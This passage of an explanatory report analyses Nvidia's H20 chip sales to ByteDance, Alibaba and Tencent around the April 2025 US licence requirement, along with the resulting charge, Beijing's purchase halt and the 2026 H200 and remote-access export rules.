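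Nvidia also sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, who resell them, so some of the 380,000 H20s may not have reached ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent by 9 April.

Nikkei Asia's reporting supports the estimate. One of its sources said several billion dollars' worth of the three companies' rush orders had shipped, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. Although it filled only part of the orders, Nvidia delivered in ten weeks what would have taken four and a half months at the 2024 pace of about $1 billion a month, a rate based on the analysts' estimate in Fortune (2025).

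H20 shipments were about to speed up when the licence notice arrived. Nvidia had averaged about $64 million of H20 sales a day since the start of the quarter. The $2.5 billion it could not ship would have averaged about $130 million a day over the quarter's last 19 days. Companies often ship more as a quarter ends, which may explain part of the increase. One more week without the requirement could have brought the buyers about 75,000 more chips.

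Nvidia still had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock in July, according to two sources in a Reuters story in The Standard. The $10.5 billion in sales it lost over the two quarters corresponds to about 875,000 chips, so the stock accounts for 70 to 80 percent of those chips. Nvidia probably never finished making the rest.

The stock and the delivered chips add up to about one million, the number that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted by the end of May. The licence requirement seems to have held back deliveries more than factory capacity did, although Nvidia's earlier production rate had looked too low to meet that deadline.

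The buyers probably had little money tied up in the undelivered chips. At the end of April, Nvidia held only $287 million in advance payments from all its customers. Either the Chinese companies had not paid Nvidia in advance for most of their orders, or Nvidia had already returned the money. The companies may also have paid deposits to distributors, however.

### The $4.5 billion charge

Nvidia had already made H20s and committed to buying materials for more before the licence requirement took effect. Its charge covered $1.9 billion for H20 inventory and $2.6 billion for purchase obligations.

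A company normally records its inventory at cost. If it no longer expects to recover that cost, it must book the shortfall immediately, and it does the same for purchases it can't cancel. It books no charge for lost sales, which don't appear in its revenue. The $4.5 billion charge is therefore based on what Nvidia had spent or owed, while the $2.5 billion and $8.0 billion in missing sales are measured at selling prices.

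Dividing the charge by the 600,000 to 700,000 chips left in July gives about $6,500 to $7,600 each, a little over half the selling price. This is only a rough guide to the cost of making an H20, because part of the charge was probably for chips that Nvidia never finished.

Nvidia saw no market for the H20 outside China. Matthew Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, said that "everyone would choose something better" (Sternlicht, 2025, *Nvidia’s chips are among the world’s hottest commodities*). Selling the chips elsewhere at a steep discount could also have taken sales from Nvidia's better products.

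The charge was about $1 billion below the April estimate because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. Kress did not say which materials, but memory is a plausible candidate, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the same type as the upgraded H20.

Nvidia counted the charge as part of the cost of the goods it sold, which reduced its gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs. Its adjusted gross profit, which excludes items such as employees' share awards, was $26.9 billion on revenue of $44.1 billion, a margin of 61.0 percent. Without the charge, it would have been $31.4 billion, or 71.3 percent. The margin had been 73.5 percent the quarter before, so the charge explains 10.3 points of the 12.5-point fall. Nvidia also attributed the fall to the early costs of more complex data-centre systems. After tax, the charge reduced net income for the quarter by about $3.7 billion, to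 $18.8 billion.

The stock that Reuters' sources described in July suggests that Nvidia kept the H20 chips it had written off. Huang had said in May that the company could neither sell nor repurpose them, and supply-chain experts told Sternlicht that they expected Nvidia to throw them away. Harsh Kumar, an analyst at Piper Sandler, hoped that Trump would lift the restriction and that Nvidia could then sell China any chips it had kept.

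## Why sales barely resumed after the US reversal

In July 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s to China again, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million from the licences that followed. That is 0.4 percent of the $16 billion in reported orders, or about 5,000 chips at $12,000 each. The US government took until August to grant any licences and wanted a share of the revenue. The bigger obstacle was probably the Chinese government, which reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying.

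### The July decision and the 15 percent share

In mid-July, Nvidia said US officials had assured it that they would soon grant licences for the H20. The Trump administration described the decision as part of its negotiations with China over rare earth magnets, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production*, a Reuters story from later that month. Many industries need these magnets, and China had limited their export during the trade war. The H20 had not changed since April, when the US government cited the risk that Chinese buyers would use it in supercomputers, so the administration either now thought that risk was smaller or thought that getting the magnets justified it.

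The licence requirement stayed in force, so Nvidia still had to apply. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress said that the government had begun reviewing applications in late July and that some Chinese customers had since received licences. Nvidia had not yet shipped them any chips.

In August, the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. But Kress said on 27 August that officials had expressed only an "expectation" and had not published a regulation. Nvidia warned investors that a demand for part of its revenue could lead to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay, as Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*.

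The 15 percent payment would have been about $1,800 on a $12,000 chip, or between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion on all of Nvidia's unsold stock. It gave Nvidia little reason to hold the chips back, because the company had already booked a loss on them and most of the remaining 85 percent would have been profit. The unclear legal position may have delayed some shipments, but it is a weak explanation for why sales stayed so low.

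### The dispute over selling the H20

Members of Congress from both parties condemned the July decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for Progress and the leaders of the House committee on China had already opposed the exports. The critics' main technical point was that the H20 is good at inference, and Lennart Heim of RAND agreed.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that export controls encourage China to develop its own chips and shut American companies out of the market. Nvidia's chips work with its own software tools, so developers who move to Huawei's chips have to adapt their programs and then have less reason to switch back. Huang also wanted Chinese developers as customers because he thought their open-source models were excellent. He estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion for the year if Nvidia could offer competitive products there.

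The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of work. Nvidia's unsold stock and the 300,000 H20s it reportedly ordered in July come to about 950,000 chips. For work limited by arithmetic speed, such as training, these would match about 140,000 H100s. For inference limited by memory bandwidth, they would match about 1.1 million H100s.

They also disagreed about whether H20s would replace Chinese chips or add to them. The second view seems closer to the truth in the short run. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H20 shipments cost it little revenue and increase China's total computing power. As late as December 2026, people familiar with the big Chinese companies' plans said domestic production could not keep up with demand, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), another Reuters story.

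Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because software habits take years to change. In August 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1, a model with a feature that improves its performance on Chinese-made chips. Huang had warned about this kind of shift, but renewed H20 sales might not have prevented it. The April cutoff had shown Chinese developers that the US could stop their supply in a day, so they had reason to prepare for other chips even while they could buy Nvidia's.

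### Beijing's intervention

In late July, two sources told Reuters that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC. One said strong Chinese demand had persuaded Nvidia not to rely only on its existing stock. Huang had said restarting the supply chain would take nine months, so the new chips would have arrived around April 2026.

In August, The Information reported that China's internet regulator had ordered companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips. Three people briefed on the matter said the regulator had cited data security. According to Gordon, Bloomberg and the Financial Times also reported official pressure to stop buying, but said it fell particularly on companies with government ties. It is therefore unclear how strict the instruction to the big private companies was.

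The security concern came from a US debate about how to stop chip smuggling. One idea was to build in a "back door", a hidden way into the chip, or a "kill switch" to disable it remotely. Chinese officials asked whether the chips sold to China already had such features. Nvidia strongly denied it, and Huang said the chips posed no threat to China's national security. Buyers have no easy way to check a chip's circuits for hidden functions, so a denial can't fully settle the question.

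Security was probably not the only motive. The Information described an order to suspend purchases, which would not affect the hundreds of thousands of H20s already in Chinese data centres, even though a back door in those chips would be just as dangerous. But a halt to purchases would send business to Chinese chipmakers. Investors seem to have expected them to gain. Shares in the AI chip designer Cambricon rose 15.7 percent on the day after Nvidia's August results.

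Beijing's actions also lend some support to Huang's argument that Nvidia's sales slowed the growth of Chinese chipmakers. If Chinese officials held back Nvidia's chips to help domestic producers, they must have believed this too.

China had other ways to put pressure on Nvidia. In 2024 it had opened an antitrust investigation into the company's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Officials were also asking whether Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers by complying with US export controls. If they decided it did, Nvidia could not have obeyed both governments.

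### H20 sales after the April cutoff

Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the three months to 27 July, a quarter in which it had once expected about $8 billion. It sold about $650 million worth to a single customer outside China, or about 54,000 chips at $12,000 each. This was more than Nvidia and outside analysts might have expected, since they had seen no real market for the H20 outside China. The sale allowed Nvidia to reverse $180 million of its $4.5 billion charge.

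Nvidia left the H20 out of its revenue forecast for the following quarter. It said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues eased, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*. The $60 million total comes from *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in Nvidia's annual report for the year to 25 January 2026. It is 3 percent of the $2 billion low estimate, although Nvidia had about twice as long to make the sales.

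The US licences covered only certain H20 products and certain customers, so they may have limited sales too. But Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of chips ready and buyers who had been eager in July. The reported order from the Chinese regulator best explains why so little of that demand turned into sales. The next year, the US approved a stronger chip, and Beijing again kept most companies from buying it.

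### What the stockpile did for its buyers

An H20 delivered in March 2025 can keep processing users' requests for years, so buyers could still use their stockpiles after the April licence requirement. The requirement mainly kept them from adding more chips as their services grew.

By that measure, the rush gained the companies little time. The H20s that Nvidia delivered before the cutoff would have covered purchases at the 2024 pace for about two months after it, until about mid-June. DeepSeek's popularity had increased the need for chips, so the real margin was probably shorter, unless the companies had also stockpiled H20s in 2024.

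This fits the May 2025 statement by Tencent's president, Martin Lau, that chips were in short supply despite the company's stockpile. The strong demand reported in July also suggests that Chinese companies had not bought enough in the spring.

H20s are slow at training, so the stockpile was more useful for running AI services than for building new models. In July 2026, analysts were still describing a "frontier training bottleneck" in China (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*, South China Morning Post).

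### Chips abroad and what H20 figures miss

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips in other countries. Buying them there was difficult, because since November 2023 the US has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance in May 2026 clarifying that this still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Renting was easier, because a data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, could buy the chips and sell computing time on them to a Chinese customer. AsiaOne reported that renting became a crucial way for Chinese developers to train their most advanced models.

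Some chips also entered China illegally. Reuters reported in July 2025 that China had a booming business repairing banned Nvidia chips, many of them smuggled.

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies includes much more than H20 sales. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report, counts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. Nvidia adopted this method in late 2025 and recalculated earlier years, which raised the fiscal 2025 figure from $17 billion to $25.0 billion. The table's H20 amount for fiscal 2025 is an outside estimate for calendar 2024, which is almost the same period.

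| | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers with headquarters in China | $25.0 billion | $19.7 billion |
| H20 sales to China | about $12 billion | about $4.7 billion |
| Everything else | about $13 billion | about $15 billion |

Nvidia's H20 sales fell by about 60 percent, but its total revenue from Chinese companies fell by only 21 percent. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s to China but still billed customers there for $2.8 billion.

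"Everything else" includes graphics cards for video games, networking equipment and chips for cars, as well as any other AI chips. Nvidia does not break this revenue down by country. Its sales outside data centres were $22.2 billion worldwide in fiscal 2026, so $15 billion would be two-thirds of that. Chinese companies are unlikely to have bought so large a share, even though some make graphics cards for sale abroad, so some of the $15 billion was probably for data centres.

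The figures are not a good measure of the computing power available to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. They include products that Chinese manufacturers resell abroad and leave out rented chips, which Nvidia sells to the data centre's owner. They may also leave out H20s that reached China through server makers based elsewhere. If so, "everything else" is larger than the table shows.

ByteDance's reported spending also suggests that it had other sources of chips. A press report put its Nvidia purchases for 2025 at about 85 billion yuan, or about $11.6 billion, more than twice what Nvidia earned from H20 sales to all of China in fiscal 2026. If the report is accurate, ByteDance must have spent most of that money on products other than the H20, perhaps for data centres abroad.

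### The H200 and the new limits of 2026

In January 2026, the US eased export rules for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exports to China of the H200 and weaker chips already on sale in the US. The bureau now reviews applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2023 test had no limit on memory bandwidth.

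Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers. Exporters can ship no more than half as many units to China and Macau as they have shipped to customers in the US. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips before export. Because Nvidia has to bring H200s into the US for inspection, they are subject to a 25 percent import tariff, which gives the government a larger share than it had wanted from H20 sales.

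Nvidia received a licence for small numbers of H200s in February but had not sold any under that licence when it filed its annual report later that month. Beijing held back purchases to support Chinese chipmakers. In July 2026, Beijing began to make exceptions for selected companies, which had to explain why a domestic chip would not meet their needs.

By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland and allowed deliveries to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. Hong Kong may be one of the few places that suits both governments, because US export rules treat it as part of China, and BIS still presumes it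 will deny licences for Chinese companies' data centres in most other countries.

An H200 is about 6.7 times as fast as an H20 at arithmetic, so those 20,000 H200s could do as much training as about 134,000 H20s. For inference limited by memory bandwidth, they would replace fewer than 33,000 H20s, less than a tenth of the number Nvidia delivered in early 2025.

In November 2026, the US restricted the rental of computing power abroad. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its limits on physical exports. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

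The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is only about 760 H200s, and the bureau counts linked data centres together. The rule took effect on 19 November and gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced AI chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a risk of diversion.

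The rule came a week after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia's latest forecast, for the quarter to January 2027, assumes no revenue from AI chips for data centres in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

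ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are now moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, four people told Reuters, according to the AsiaOne story. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips and may redirect up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. It expects Huawei to remain its largest domestic supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chip designs and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

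These suppliers may not be able to meet the demand. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding, and the November rule made it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC and Samsung. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity. The companies have not decided how much money to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rule.
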